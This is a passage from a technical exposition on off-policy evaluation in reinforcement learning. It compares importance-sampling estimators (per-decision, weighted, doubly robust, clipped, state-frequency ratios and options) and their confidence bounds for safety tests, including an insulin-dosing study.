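Chandak, Shankar and Thomas developed their method to bound the *variance* of π_e's returns, which can matter when a treatment's outcomes are good on average but erratic. If G is a run's unscaled return, the variance is the mean of G² minus the square of the mean of G. An upper bound on the variance therefore needs an upper bound on the mean of wG², which uses the tail switch, and a lower bound on the square of the mean of wG. The error probability δ has to cover both bounds.

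Using the sample variance of the weighted returns instead would be a mistake. Chandak and colleagues prove that this estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. In the running example, where every return is 1, π_e's returns have no variance, but the weighted returns have a variance of 468 at T = 20.

They tested guaranteed and bootstrap bounds on simulators of type 1 diabetes and a recommender system, and on a 4 × 4 gridworld, a standard task in which an agent moves around a grid. For each log size they ran 100 trials with δ = 0.05 and counted how often each bound was on the wrong side of the true variance. The guaranteed bounds failed no more often than δ but were conservative, while the bootstrap bounds were tighter but could fail more often than δ.

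With 100 trials, the observed error rates are imprecise. A bound with a true error rate of exactly 5% would still fail eight or more times in about 13% of such experiments, so a small excess over 5% is weak evidence that a bound's true rate is above 5%.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long runs, since only the gridworld had several decisions per run. The recommender made a single decision. In the diabetes simulator, each step was a minute of a patient's day, but the policy set the parameters of an insulin controller only once, so the horizon was also effectively one. In the recommender and the gridworld, π_b was an equal mixture of π_e and a random policy, so no step ratio could exceed 2.

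Chandak and colleagues prove that the bootstrap's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the estimator's third moment is bounded. Bounded weights satisfy this condition, and so does the dangerous case at T = 50, even though a bootstrap on wH fails there in 89% of logs with 10,000 runs. The proof allows this because it does not specify the constant in front of 1/√n, which can be enormous for long runs. In that example, a log needs about 250,000 runs before the chance of seeing no harm drops to 5%.

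### Writing the constraint so that thin data lead to refusal

The limits "harm must be at most 1%", "the mean of −H must be at least −0.01" and "the mean of 1 − H must be at least 0.99" are equivalent for π_e but not for a test on logged data. At T = 50, a t-test on −wH passes the harmful policy, as does one on wH, because every value is zero in both. A missing run counts against the policy only in the last version. The rule is to write the constraint, before multiplying by the weight, as a floor on a quantity that is never negative and equals zero for the worst possible run.

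If harm comes in degrees, the analyst has to know the largest possible amount. For example, the analyst replaces a cost between 0 and 10,000 dollars with 10,000 minus the cost. If harm has no upper limit, a run missing from the log could be arbitrarily bad, and this method cannot bound the expected harm. Setting the maximum far too high is safe but makes the bound looser, because each missing run then counts as causing that much harm. When harm is rare, wH usually has a much lower variance than w(1 − H), but a low sample variance on a log is not a good reason to prefer wH, because the sample variance is also zero when the harmful runs are missing from the log.

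Often the limit is relative, such as no more harm than the current policy causes. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) handles this by giving each kind of undesirable behaviour its own reward. For each reward, the candidate's lower bound from importance sampling must exceed an upper bound on the current policy's expected reward. The upper bound allows for uncertainty in the current policy's performance, and comes from a t-test on that policy's own runs, which need no weights. With l candidates, each bound uses δ/(l + 1) so that they all hold together. As above, each reward should be non-negative for missing runs to count against the candidate.

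Rewriting the constraint does not always fix an approximate interval. In the earlier example of two identical policies and a log of 50 runs without a failure, no weight is missing, so a t-test on w(1 − H) gives an upper bound on harm of 0, the same as a t-test on wH. With Gaffke's bound on w(1 − H), the upper bound on harm is about 0.06.

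## Lowering the variance while keeping the product of ratios

Every test so far has multiplied a run's whole return by its whole weight. Other estimators use the same step ratios and usually vary less. But the guaranteed bounds that work best for long runs also require independent values with a known lower limit, and some of these estimators fail one of these two conditions.

### Per-decision weighting

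An action cannot affect a reward that came before it. *Per-decision importance sampling*, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2000, therefore multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to its own step. With w_t for the product of the first t step ratios, and r_t for the reward after any discounting and rescaling, a run's estimate is

X = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_T r_T

The omitted ratios have mean 1 whatever happened earlier in the run, so X is still unbiased. If every reward is non-negative, X is non-negative too, and the truncated bound, the betting bounds and Gaffke's bound all apply to it. To ensure this, the analyst should subtract the lowest possible reward at each step instead of R_min from the total.

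Suppose each step in the running example gives a reward of 1/T, so every return is 1. At T = 20, per-decision weighting lowers the variance of one run's estimate from 468 to 27.6 and the estimate's range from 12,089 to 1,612. With 10,000 runs, the t-test's lower bound rises from 0.64 to 0.91, and the truncated bound rises from 0.50 to at least 0.70 with a threshold near 90.

At T = 50 the variance falls from 4.75 million to about 47,000, which is still far too high. It also still grows by a factor of 1.36 per step, because the last rewards are weighted by nearly the full product of ratios. But since rewards are non-negative, the analyst can use only the early ones to bound the return from below. The first 20 steps supply 40% of the return, so a lower bound of 0.70 on their average reward gives a lower bound of 0.28 for the whole run, compared with 0.04 from the truncated bound on whole-run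 weights. The analyst has to choose the cut-off step without looking at the test runs.

If the only reward comes at the last step, the per-decision estimate is identical to the plain one. The two are also identical when the test limits the share of harmful runs. A run counts as free of harm only once it has ended, so w(1 − H) must include every ratio.

### When per-decision weighting raises the variance

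Liu and colleagues use two-step problems to show that dropping ratios unrelated to a reward can increase the variance. In each problem, π_b chooses between actions a1 and a2 with equal probability.

In one problem, π_e picks a1 with probability 0.6 at both steps. The first step always pays 1 and the second pays 1 only for a2. The four possible runs are equally likely under π_b:

| Actions | Return | Weight | Plain estimate | Per-decision estimate |
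|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a1 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| a1, a2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| a2, a1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| a2, a2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

Both estimates average 1.4, the true value. The plain one has a variance of 0.12 and the per-decision one has a variance of 0.2448.

The reason lies in the covariance between the two rewards' terms. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance:

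| | Plain | Per-decision |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first reward's term | 0.0816 | 0.0400 |
| Variance of the second reward's term | 0.1728 | 0.1728 |
| Twice the covariance | −0.1344 | 0.0320 |
| Total | 0.1200 | 0.2448 |

Per-decision weighting halves the variance of the first term. But π_e prefers a1 and the second step rewards a2, so runs with high returns have low weights. In the plain estimate, the high returns and low weights partly cancel. Removing the second ratio from the first reward destroys this cancellation, which adds more variance than the reduction in the first term removes.

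In another of their problems, π_e is the same, but each choice of a2 gives a reward of 1 and a1 gives 0. Per-decision weighting raises the variance from 0.2304 to 0.2688, for the same reason. A third problem has the same rewards, but its π_e picks a1 with probability 0.6 at the first step and 0.4 at the second, so the rewarded action is the more likely one at the second step. Here per-decision weighting lowers the variance from 0.5424 to 0.4528.

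Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which per-decision weighting cannot increase the variance. For every starting state and every pair of steps t ≤ k, the weight up to step k must be positively correlated with that weight times the reward at step t. They expect this to hold when π_e favours runs with high rewards, for example when it is close to optimal. A candidate that a search picks for its high estimated return will often favour such runs, but the condition is hard to check. It is simpler to compare the two sample variances on the search runs and choose a method before looking at the test runs, though these variances are unreliable over long horizons.

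The variance's growth with T depends on the discount factor γ. Liu and colleagues prove that the per-decision variance still grows exponentially if γ is near 1 and π_e's expected reward doesn't fade toward zero. It grows no faster than T² if γ times the largest step ratio is at most 1, which in the running example means γ ≤ 0.625. Their upper bound based on the second moment relaxes this to γ² × 1.36 ≤ 1, or γ ≤ 0.857. At γ = 0.857, a reward 20 steps ahead counts for only about 5% of an immediate one, so few problems with important late outcomes will meet even the milder condition.

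### Weighted importance sampling

*Weighted*, or self-normalised, importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

estimate = (w_1 R_1 + … + w_n R_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

Here w_i and R_i are the full weight and return of run i. The result is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. It is *consistent* because the average weight approaches 1 as the log grows.

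Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is R_1, whose mean is π_b's expected return. The bias shrinks with many runs, but if one run has most of the weight, the estimate is close to that run's return. Even the most unusual run in a log from π_b is often less extreme than an ordinary run of π_e.

If the return is the share of steps on which the policy picks A, π_b's expected return is 0.5 and π_e's is 0.8. At T = 20 with 10,000 runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.20 for plain importance sampling and 0.03 for the weighted version, whose bias is only about −0.007. At T = 50, a typical log has no run with more than 38 A's. The plain estimate is then about 0.2, while the weighted one is about 0.73, which is much closer to 0.8 but still off in the direction of π_b's value.

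The accuracy at T = 50 depends on the missing runs resembling the logged ones, which happens to be true in this example. Weighted importance sampling in effect assumes that runs missing from the log have the same average return as the weighted runs in it. In the earlier case, runs with 39 or more A's return 0 and all others return 1. The true value is 0.29, but in the 64% of logs that contain no run with 39 or more A's, the weighted estimate and every bootstrap resample of it are exactly 1. A plain average of w·R would at least be low, because the missing weight lowers it.

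Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that proved the variance of weighted importance sampling also grows at least exponentially in the worst case.

### A guaranteed bound for the weighted estimate

Dividing by a shared sum makes the runs' contributions depend on one another, so the bounds for averages of independent values no longer apply. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a separate one for problems with a single decision per run. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x ≥ 2,

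μ ≥ B × (estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

where ε = √( 2(V + U) × (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) ), and any negative value counts as zero. For δ = 0.05, x is about 3.69.

V measures how far the estimate could move if we replaced the logged actions one at a time with fresh draws from π_b. U is the average of V over all the actions π_b might have taken in the same situations. B corrects for bias. It equals 1 when the two policies coincide and falls as the importance weights become more uneven. The last term allows for the chance that the logged situations were unrepresentative.

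The analyst computes V, U and B by simulation, repeatedly redrawing the actions in the logged situations and calculating the new weights. This requires π_b's probabilities but no model of the rewards. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Kuzborskij and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than its main competitors.

The theorem doesn't extend to long runs. When each run has one decision, a different action leaves the logged situation unchanged, so the analyst can calculate that action's ratio. In a run of 20 steps, a different first action may lead to states that the log never recorded, and redrawing the run would require a model of the environment. The theorem also requires "one-hot" rewards, meaning that in each situation exactly one action earns 1 and the others earn 0, as in classification when only the correct label earns a reward.

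Extending the theorem would probably not help much here, because ε would be large. V is roughly twice the reciprocal of the effective sample size, which is typically 56 at T = 20. That would make ε about 0.8, so the bound could hardly exceed 0.2 even if every return were 1. By comparison, Gaffke's bound on the plain weighted returns is 0.78.

### Subtracting a model's predictions

If the analyst has a model that predicts returns, importance weighting only has to correct the model's errors. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for sequential decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the model's prediction of the remaining return after action a in state s, and let V(s) now stand for the average of Q(s, a) over π_e's actions. Without discounting, a run's *doubly robust* estimate is

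X = V(s_1) + sum over t of w_t × [ r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − Q(s_t, a_t) ]

with V equal to zero after the last step. Each bracket is the model's error at one step. If the model were exact and the environment had no randomness, every bracket would be zero and every run would give the right answer.

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is inaccurate. Given the run so far, the mean of w_t Q(s_t, a_t) under π_b is w_(t−1) V(s_t), so the predictions cancel on average. Statisticians call such an added quantity a *control variate*. Its mean is zero, and it reduces the variance if it tends to offset the errors in the original estimate. The method is called "doubly robust" because the average estimate is right if either the action probabilities or the model's predictions are right. The analyst has to build the model from other data, such as the search runs, because fitting it to the test runs would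 make the estimates from those runs depend on one another.

A bad model can still raise the variance. Suppose every return is 0 but the model always predicts 1. The plain estimate is 0 for every run. The doubly robust estimate is 1 − w, which also has mean 0, but its variance at T = 20 is 468.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with self-normalisation. Their weighted doubly robust estimator replaces each w_t with its share of the total weight at step t. They also proposed MAGIC, an estimator that blends importance sampling with the model's forecasts. They report mean squared errors that are often orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods. This matters a great deal for ranking candidates, but a low mean squared error does not establish what a safety test needs, which is a limit on how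 often the estimate is too high by more than its margin.

### What no unbiased estimator can remove

Jiang and Li also proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Write v(s) for π_e's true expected return from state s onwards, and let w_0 be 1. For a single run, the variance is at least

Var( v(s_1) ) + sum over t of the mean of w_t² × Var( r_t + v(s_(t+1)) given s_t and a_t )

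The variances in this formula come from the environment's random starting state, rewards and transitions. A perfect model removes the variance from π_b's choice of actions, and the doubly robust estimator then attains the limit. However, the squared weight still multiplies the variance from the environment.

Suppose each step in the running example gives a reward of 1/T with probability one half, whichever action the policy picks. The true value is 0.5, and a perfect model predicts half of the largest possible remaining return.

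| Estimator | Variance, T = 20 | Variance, T = 50 | Possible values, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 123 | 1.2 million | 0 to 12,089 |
| Per-decision | 8.0 | 13,600 | 0 to 1,612 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 1.1 | 1,800 | −805 to 806 |

At T = 50, the average of 10,000 runs has a standard deviation of 0.42 even with a perfect model, which is large given that the true value must lie between 0 and 1.

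An analyst who knew that actions don't affect rewards here could average the logged returns, with a variance of 0.0125 per run at T = 20. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers estimators that must be unbiased in every environment, including those where each reward may depend on the whole history. Going below the limit requires an assumption about the environment, usually that the current state contains everything about the past that matters. Analysts can then use ratios of state frequencies.

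### Why a better model can loosen the guaranteed bound

In the table, a perfect model cuts the per-decision variance by a factor of seven but leaves the distance between the lowest and highest values at about 1,612. The interval shifts so that half of it lies below zero, because a run with a large weight and a reward below the prediction now gives a large negative estimate.

This rules out simple truncation. Replacing values above c with c still lowers the mean, but the truncated values no longer lie between 0 and c, so the range term must cover the whole interval from −805 to c. Truncating the low values as well would raise the mean and could make the lower bound wrong.

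Gaffke's bound also depends on the lowest value an estimate can take. For per-decision estimates that value is 0, and with 10,000 runs at T = 20 the bound is about 0.46. For doubly robust estimates it is −805, and the bound falls to about 0.26, even though their variance is much smaller. At T = 50 the bound for doubly robust estimates is below −100,000. With a t-test at T = 20, switching to doubly robust estimates instead raises the bound from 0.45 to 0.48.

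The tail switch from the test for harm is a special case of the doubly robust estimate. If the model predicts the same constant ξ everywhere, the estimate reduces to ξ + w(R − ξ), where ξ = 0 suits a lower bound and ξ = 1 an upper bound. Predictions between 0 and 1 usually lower the variance, but they leave a long tail on each side.

For a guaranteed lower bound, I would therefore use per-decision weighting with non-negative rewards and use the model only to choose the candidate. Doubly robust estimates make more sense in an approximate test, if the log's importance weights pass the checks.

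### The diabetes study

The insulin experiment from the first section is an example of such an approximate test. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the 2017 preprint, describes the design. The bolus calculator computes

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + (meal size) / CR

where CR and CF are settings that a doctor tunes for each patient. The doctor starts with a range for each setting, here 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Every day the system draws one pair of settings at random from these ranges.

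The algorithm considered 27 candidates, each a uniform distribution over a region covering a quarter of the original area. It accepted a candidate as safe only if a t-test indicated that low blood sugar would not become more common. With 27 candidates, each bound used δ/28, or about 0.0018. The algorithm then chose the accepted candidate with the highest estimated return.

The random choice in this design happens once a day, so each day has a single ratio instead of a product over time. That ratio is 4 if the settings fall inside the candidate's region and 0 otherwise. The algorithm drops the days outside the region and rescales the rest. Because the distributions are uniform, the estimate is then an ordinary average over the days inside the region, about 45 out of 180.

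The control variate came from the same simulator with different patient settings. This model was inaccurate enough that the CR and CF values that scored best in it would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the study's actual target. The model's predictions still reduced the variance, and the importance weighting corrected their errors.

The algorithm used the control variate in the earlier result, where it proposed no harmful changes. Without the control variate, the results were similar but slightly weaker, and the algorithm sometimes proposed a harmful change, with a probability well below 0.05 according to the preprint. The safety test caused some delay. The comparison algorithm, which had no such test, needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its proposals were safe. The algorithm with the test began to propose changes frequently after 100 to 150 days.

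Seeing no harmful change in 200 trials at a given amount of data is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The preprint's trials all used one simulated adult, so they provide little evidence about other patients. In the 2019 article, Thomas and colleagues call the application a proof of principle. The study supports combining a t-test with a control variate when each run has one moderate ratio, but it provides no evidence about long products of ratios.

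### Clipping individual ratios

Another way to keep the product small is to clip each step ratio ρ to min(ρ, c) before multiplying. This lowers the variance and the range, and keeps both finite even when the original ratios are unbounded. If returns are non-negative, clipping can only lower the estimate's mean, so every lower bound remains valid. An upper bound on harm would need the clipped weights in w(1 − H), as with truncation.

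The difficulty is that the bias compounds. After clipping, the mean ratio in a state is

sum over actions a of min( π_e(a | s), c × π_b(a | s) )

In the running example, clipping at 1.5 lowers A's ratio from 1.6 to 1.5 and leaves B's unchanged. The mean ratio falls from 1 to 0.95, so the mean weight falls from 1 to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 at T = 20 and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 at T = 50. At T = 20 the second moment drops from 469 to 42, but the largest weight is still 3,325.

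Truncating the whole product works better here, because it changes only the few runs with very large weights, while clipping shrinks the weight of every run that contains an A. With a threshold of 50, the truncated mean is 0.65. Per-decision weighting reduces the loss from clipping, because early rewards are multiplied by fewer clipped ratios. With equal rewards at each of the 20 steps, it raises the clipped mean from 0.36 to 0.61.

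The analyst can calculate the mean clipped ratio in each state from the two policies alone, and so work out the worst-case loss before looking at the test data. Dividing the clipped ratios in a state by this mean gives exact step ratios for a different policy. With c = 1.5, that policy picks A with probability 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, instead of 0.8. An analyst who would accept this policy in place of the original candidate can test it directly, without bias from clipping.

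## Replacing the product with ratios of state frequencies, and what must be assumed

An estimator can have a variance below Jiang and Li's limit if the environment is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state contains everything about the past that affects later rewards and states. An analyst who assumes this can ignore how a run reached a state and consider only how often each policy reaches it.

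Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, applied this idea to runs that go on indefinitely, using the long-run share of time each policy spends in each state. Xie and colleagues developed a version for runs of fixed length, with separate ratios for each step, and called it *marginalised importance sampling*.

### One ratio for each reward

Let d_e(s, a) be the probability that a run of π_e is in state s and takes action a at step t, and let d_b(s, a) be the same probability for π_b. A run's estimate is

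X = sum over t of [ d_e(s_t, a_t) / d_b(s_t, a_t) ] × r_t

Each bracket is a ratio of two state frequencies times a single-step ratio. The pair (s, a) occurs under π_b with probability d_b(s, a). This probability cancels the denominator, so the mean of X is π_e's expected return.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the new ratio, d_e(s, a)/d_b(s, a), is the mean of the old weight w_t, the product of the first t step ratios, over all runs of π_b that are in state s and take action a at step t. Multiplying a history's w_t by its probability under π_b gives its probability under π_e. Summing these products over every history that ends in (s, a) therefore gives d_e(s, a), and dividing by d_b(s, a) gives the mean.

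The running example has only one state, so the ratio of state frequencies is 1 and each weight is just the step ratio. Suppose each A earns a reward of 1/T. At T = 20, each A adds 1.6/20 = 0.08 to the estimate and each B adds nothing. The variance is 0.08² × 0.25 = 0.0016 for one step and 20 × 0.0016 = 0.032 for 20 independent steps.

| Estimator | Variance per run, T = 20 | Variance per run, T = 50 | Largest value, T = 20 |
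|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 416 | 4.2 million | 12,089 |
| Per-decision | 21.7 | 36,800 | 1,612 |
| State-action ratio | 0.032 | 0.013 | 1.6 |

If the ratios are known, X is non-negative and independent across runs, so all the guaranteed bounds apply. With 10,000 runs, even the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound is about 0.78 at both horizons, compared with a true value of 0.8.

The idea also works with many states. Liu, Tang and colleagues give the example of states arranged in a circle, where π_b usually moves clockwise and π_e moves counterclockwise with the same high probability. If runs start at a random point on the circle, both policies visit every state equally often, so again only one step ratio remains. If the probability of moving in the usual direction is 0.8, that ratio has a second moment of 3.25, while the product over 20 steps has a second moment of about 17 billion.

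### How the variance grows, and when it is worse

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance is at most of order T² if the ratios are bounded and known exactly and the state frequencies meet a continuity condition. With returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, the variance therefore stays below a fixed limit however long the runs are.

The variance of the rescaled estimate does not always fall with T as it does in the running example. In one of their problems, the first action leads to one of two chains of states, and only one chain gives a reward. If π_b picks a chain at random and π_e always picks the rewarded one, the rescaled estimate is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1 at every horizon.

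On short runs, the new state-action estimator can have higher variance than the plain one. In the earlier two-step problem, where π_e picks a1 with probability 0.6 at both steps and each a2 earns 1, its variance is 0.32, against 0.2304 for the plain estimator. The cause is the same as for per-decision weighting. The run with the highest return takes a2 twice, and the full product reduces its estimate to 1.28, while the state-action ratios give 1.6. If the same problem continues for more steps, the plain estimator has the lower variance up to ten steps, but not at eleven. At 20 steps, the plain estimator's variance is about nine times that of the state-action estimator.

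### Estimating the ratios

In practice, nobody knows how often π_e would reach each state. Xie and colleagues estimate this one step at a time:

1. At the first step, use the share of logged runs that start in each state. Both policies start alike.
2. For each state s at step t, take the runs that were in s and weight each by its step ratio. The weighted share that moves to s' estimates π_e's probability of moving from s to s'.
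3. Multiply by the estimated probability that π_e is in s, and add up over s. This gives π_e's probability of being in s' at the next step.
4. In each state, average the step ratio times the reward to estimate π_e's mean reward there. Multiply by the state's probability and add up over all states and steps.

The method multiplies each logged outcome by at most one ratio. It also joins pieces of different runs that pass through the same state, which the product cannot do.

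Xie and colleagues tested their method on a small, fully observed problem with 50 steps and the running example's action probabilities, where it was as accurate as a model fitted to the log. In another test, with 64 steps, runs ended up in a state they could not leave. The method's error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, but an estimator based on long-run frequencies did not improve with more data, because in the long run every policy spends all its time in that state.

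Bossens and Thomas measured the same weakness. In a task where the agent moves along a line until it reaches one end, the mean squared error at the largest size was 758 with long-run frequency ratios and 0.30 with plain importance sampling. In a taxi task that does have stable long-run frequencies, frequency ratios did better, with an error of 232 at a horizon of 1,000, compared with 8,234 for weighted importance sampling. A tester should therefore use a separate frequency ratio for each time step when runs have a definite beginning and end.

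### Why the usual bounds no longer cover the error

Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mean squared error of their estimator when its estimates are clipped to the possible range. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is roughly 4 τ_a τ_s T / n, where τ_a is the largest step ratio and τ_s is the largest state ratio. The bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially.

Chebyshev's inequality turns such a limit into a guaranteed but loose bound. In the running example with 10,000 runs, the margin would be about 0.51 at T = 20 and 0.80 at T = 50, so the lower bounds would be 0.29 and 0. The theorem also requires n to exceed 16 ln n divided by the probability of the state that π_b reaches least often. If π_b reaches some state at some step in only 1% of runs, 10,000 runs are too few. τ_s also depends on how π_e would move through the environment, which is part of what must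 be estimated from the log.

The tighter bounds can fail when estimated ratios are treated as known, because they cover only random variation around the estimator's mean, and errors in the ratios shift that mean. Suppose π_b spends half its time in each of two states, while π_e spends 20% in the first and 80% in the second. π_e earns an average of 1 per step in the first state and 0.2 in the second, so its true value is 0.36. If the estimated ratios imply 30% and 70%, the estimate converges to 0.44. With a margin of 0.02, the lower bound is about 0.42, which is above the true value in almost every log. More test data make this worse, because the margin shrinks while the bias remains.

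Fitting the ratios on the search runs keeps the test runs independent of one another, but the bias remains. Xie and colleagues also rescale the estimated state probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rescaling improves accuracy but can hide missing data, as it does in weighted importance sampling, so the tester should check the total beforehand.

Liu, Tang and colleagues provide a further check. In the long-run version, let v(s) be the estimated state ratio and ρ the step ratio. For the true ratio, and for any function f of the next state s',

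mean of [ v(s) × ρ − v(s') ] × f(s') = 0

Their method picks the v that minimizes the largest violation over a class of functions f. A tester can compute the same averages on runs not used in the fit, and reject the ratios if any average clearly differs from zero. If v has mean 1 and f is π_e's value function (its expected future reward from each state), the violation equals the bias exactly. But the tester doesn't know that function, and wouldn't need the test if they did. Passing the check with a few chosen functions therefore does not show that the bias is small.

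### When the recorded state leaves something out

Replacing w_t by its average is valid only if the reward does not depend on the earlier history once the state and action are known. The harm example at T = 20 breaks this condition, because a run is harmful if it has 16 or more A's, but the log records the same state at every step. Weighting harm at the end of the run by the last step's ratio alone gives an expected estimate of 0.8%, while π_e's true rate is 63%. The 0.8% is the harm rate when the first 19 actions come from π_b and only the last comes from π_e. The check in the previous paragraph doesn't detect this error, because the step ratio has mean 1 and every violation is zero.

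If the analyst adds the number of A's so far to the state, the variance returns to its old level. A run with k A's has weight 1.6^k × 0.4^(20−k), which depends only on k, so the average weight in each state is the weight itself. The same happens whenever every history is its own state. Each state can then be reached in only one way, so the new ratio equals the old product and the estimator is per-decision importance sampling again.

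Xie and colleagues cite a result of Jiang and Li that when the state is the whole history of observations, every estimator's error must grow faster than polynomially with the horizon. This covers environments that the log records only in part, if the missing information can depend on anything in the past. It also matters for policies with memory, because the state has to include whatever π_e takes as input. If π_e takes the whole record as input, every history becomes a separate state.

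Even when the state is complete, the state ratios must be bounded and not too large, and this requirement matters as much as the Markov assumption. The extreme case of Guo and colleagues, where only a run with T correct actions earns a reward, is a Markov decision process with 2T + 1 states. At the last step, the rewarded state and action are 2^T times as common under π_e as under π_b. If we change the final reward from 1 to 0, π_e's value falls from 1 to 0, but at T = 20 almost every log of 10,000 runs looks the same.

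Partial observation is less of a problem when the log includes the full state from time to time. Xie and colleagues test a problem in which the agent can identify only one state but returns to it every second step. They use state ratios at that state and multiply step ratios only between visits, so no product has more than two factors. On long runs, this method was more accurate than plain and weighted importance sampling.

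To look for a missing part of the state, a tester can take all the logged steps with the same state and action and check whether earlier actions predict the reward or the next state. The tester can also compare the state-action estimate with the per-decision estimate over the first few steps, while the per-decision estimate is still precise. For example, if the second step gives a reward of 1 for an A that follows a B, the true value is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the state-action estimate averages 0.40. With 10,000 runs, the per-decision estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, so the difference is obvious. Neither check would detect dependence that appears only after 40 A's.

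### Multi-step actions that both policies share

Making fewer random choices also shortens the product. An *option* is a multi-step action with a rule for choosing actions, a condition for stopping, and a set of states in which it may start. Guo and colleagues consider policies that choose among options. If both policies use the same rules inside their options, every ratio inside an option is 1, so only the choices between options affect the product.

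If the two policies in the running example chose between two five-step options with the same probabilities as before, a run of 20 steps would have only four choices. The second moment would be 1.36⁴ ≈ 3.4 instead of 469. At T = 50 it would be 21.6 instead of 4.75 million. The product also has fewer ratios if the policies choose options with the same probabilities but choose actions differently within one option. If that option lasts three steps and occurs once in a run, only three ratios remain.

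Guo and colleagues tested options on a taxi task in a 5 × 5 grid, with noisy observations of the taxi and the passenger. The behaviour policy picked a random option 30% of the time and otherwise the best one, while the evaluation policy picked a random option 5% of the time. The mean squared error was about an order of magnitude lower with two- and three-step options than with single actions. Each comparison used new data from a policy that chose among options, so the result does not show that relabelling an old log would help. If the log records which option was in force, the tester can easily check the assumption by comparing the frequencies of the actions inside each option with those that the option's rule implies.

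Some options bring a run to the same distribution of states under both policies, even though the option's inner rules differ between them. The run can then be split at that point, and the second part needs none of the ratios from the first. In the taxi task, this point is when the taxi picks up the passenger. The passenger starts at a random corner, so at pickup the taxi is equally likely to be at each of the four corners under either policy. Splitting the runs at pickup again reduced the error by about an order of magnitude.

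A tester can check the split using the earlier averaging result. Among the runs that reach a given state at the split, the product of the earlier ratios should average 1. If the average is clearly different from 1, π_e and π_b reach that state at different rates.

### Covariance testing

Guo and colleagues generalise this into a rule for dropping ratios. Split the weight of a reward r into two factors, W_1 and W_2, with W_1 having mean 1. Then

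mean of W_1 W_2 r = mean of W_2 r + covariance of W_1 and W_2 r

Dropping W_1 causes a bias equal in size to the covariance. *Incremental importance sampling* keeps only the last k ratios for each reward. It chooses k to minimise the estimated squared covariance plus the estimated variance.

They tested it on runs made of 50 short rounds that were nearly independent, as a patient's successive days might be. Each time the agent passed through a certain state, the reward in later rounds rose by 0.01. In 128 trials, its mean squared error was about an order of magnitude lower than that of any other estimator they tried, and at some sample sizes about two orders lower than that of the unweighted estimators.

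The method is risky in a safety test because the covariance is hard to estimate. It equals the mean of W_1 W_2 r minus the mean of W_2 r, and estimating the first of these means is the original problem. In the harm example at T = 50, most logs contain no harmful run, so the estimated covariance is exactly zero for any choice of k. The algorithm then has no basis for keeping any ratio, and the estimate of harm is 0. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimator approaches the true value as the log grows without limit, but that does not help with a log of 10,000 runs. A tester should compute an interval for the covariance as well as an estimate. A wide interval means there is too little evidence in the log to justify dropping the ratios, although in this example even the interval would have zero width.

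### Dropping states where the action does not matter

Bossens and Thomas's *state-based importance sampling* drops ratios according to the state instead of the time step, keeping only those from steps at which the action matters. The clearest case for dropping a ratio is a *lift state*, where every action leads to the same distribution of next states and the same reward, as when someone presses buttons in a lift that is already moving. If 30 of the 50 steps in a run were in lift states, dropping their ratios would reduce the second moment to its 20-step level without adding bias.

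In practice, the method has to find such states. One version uses the covariance test and shares its weakness. The other fits a model to the log and drops a state if the predicted return under π_e differs by less than ε between actions at every step. With a perfect model, each visit to a dropped state adds at most ε to the bias. Thirty visits with ε = 0.001 would add at most 0.03, which the tester could subtract from the lower bound. Model errors add to this bias and may be largest in states that π_b rarely visited.

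| Task | Estimator | Error with all states | Error after dropping states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with lifts, largest size | Plain | 0.303 | 0.003 |
| Line with lifts, largest size | Per-decision | 15.2 | 0.13 |
| Random version, size 13 | Weighted | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Inventory, 1,000 runs | Weighted | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| Inventory, 1,000 runs | State-frequency ratios | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Taxi, horizon 1,000 | Weighted per-decision | 4,876 | 4,653 |

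These are mean squared errors on different scales, so only the last two columns can be compared, and only within a row. The gain was large when a task had many states where the action hardly mattered, and small in the taxi task. There was no gain in the third row.

If π_b acts at random, the tester can check a supposed lift state directly by comparing the next states and rewards that follow each action there. This comparison uses no weights, so it is precise if π_b visited the state often and tried each action.

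Even when the action matters in the dropped states, the shortened weight is the correct weight for a different policy, as with clipped ratios. This policy follows π_b in the dropped states and π_e everywhere else. The guaranteed bounds apply to it if the analyst chose the dropped states without using the test runs, so a user who would accept this policy in place of π_e can still have an exact guarantee.

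### Intervals from value functions

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, avoid importance weights altogether. Let Q(s, a) be π_e's expected discounted future reward after action a in state s. The true Q satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = mean of [ r + γ Q(s', a') ], with a' drawn from π_e

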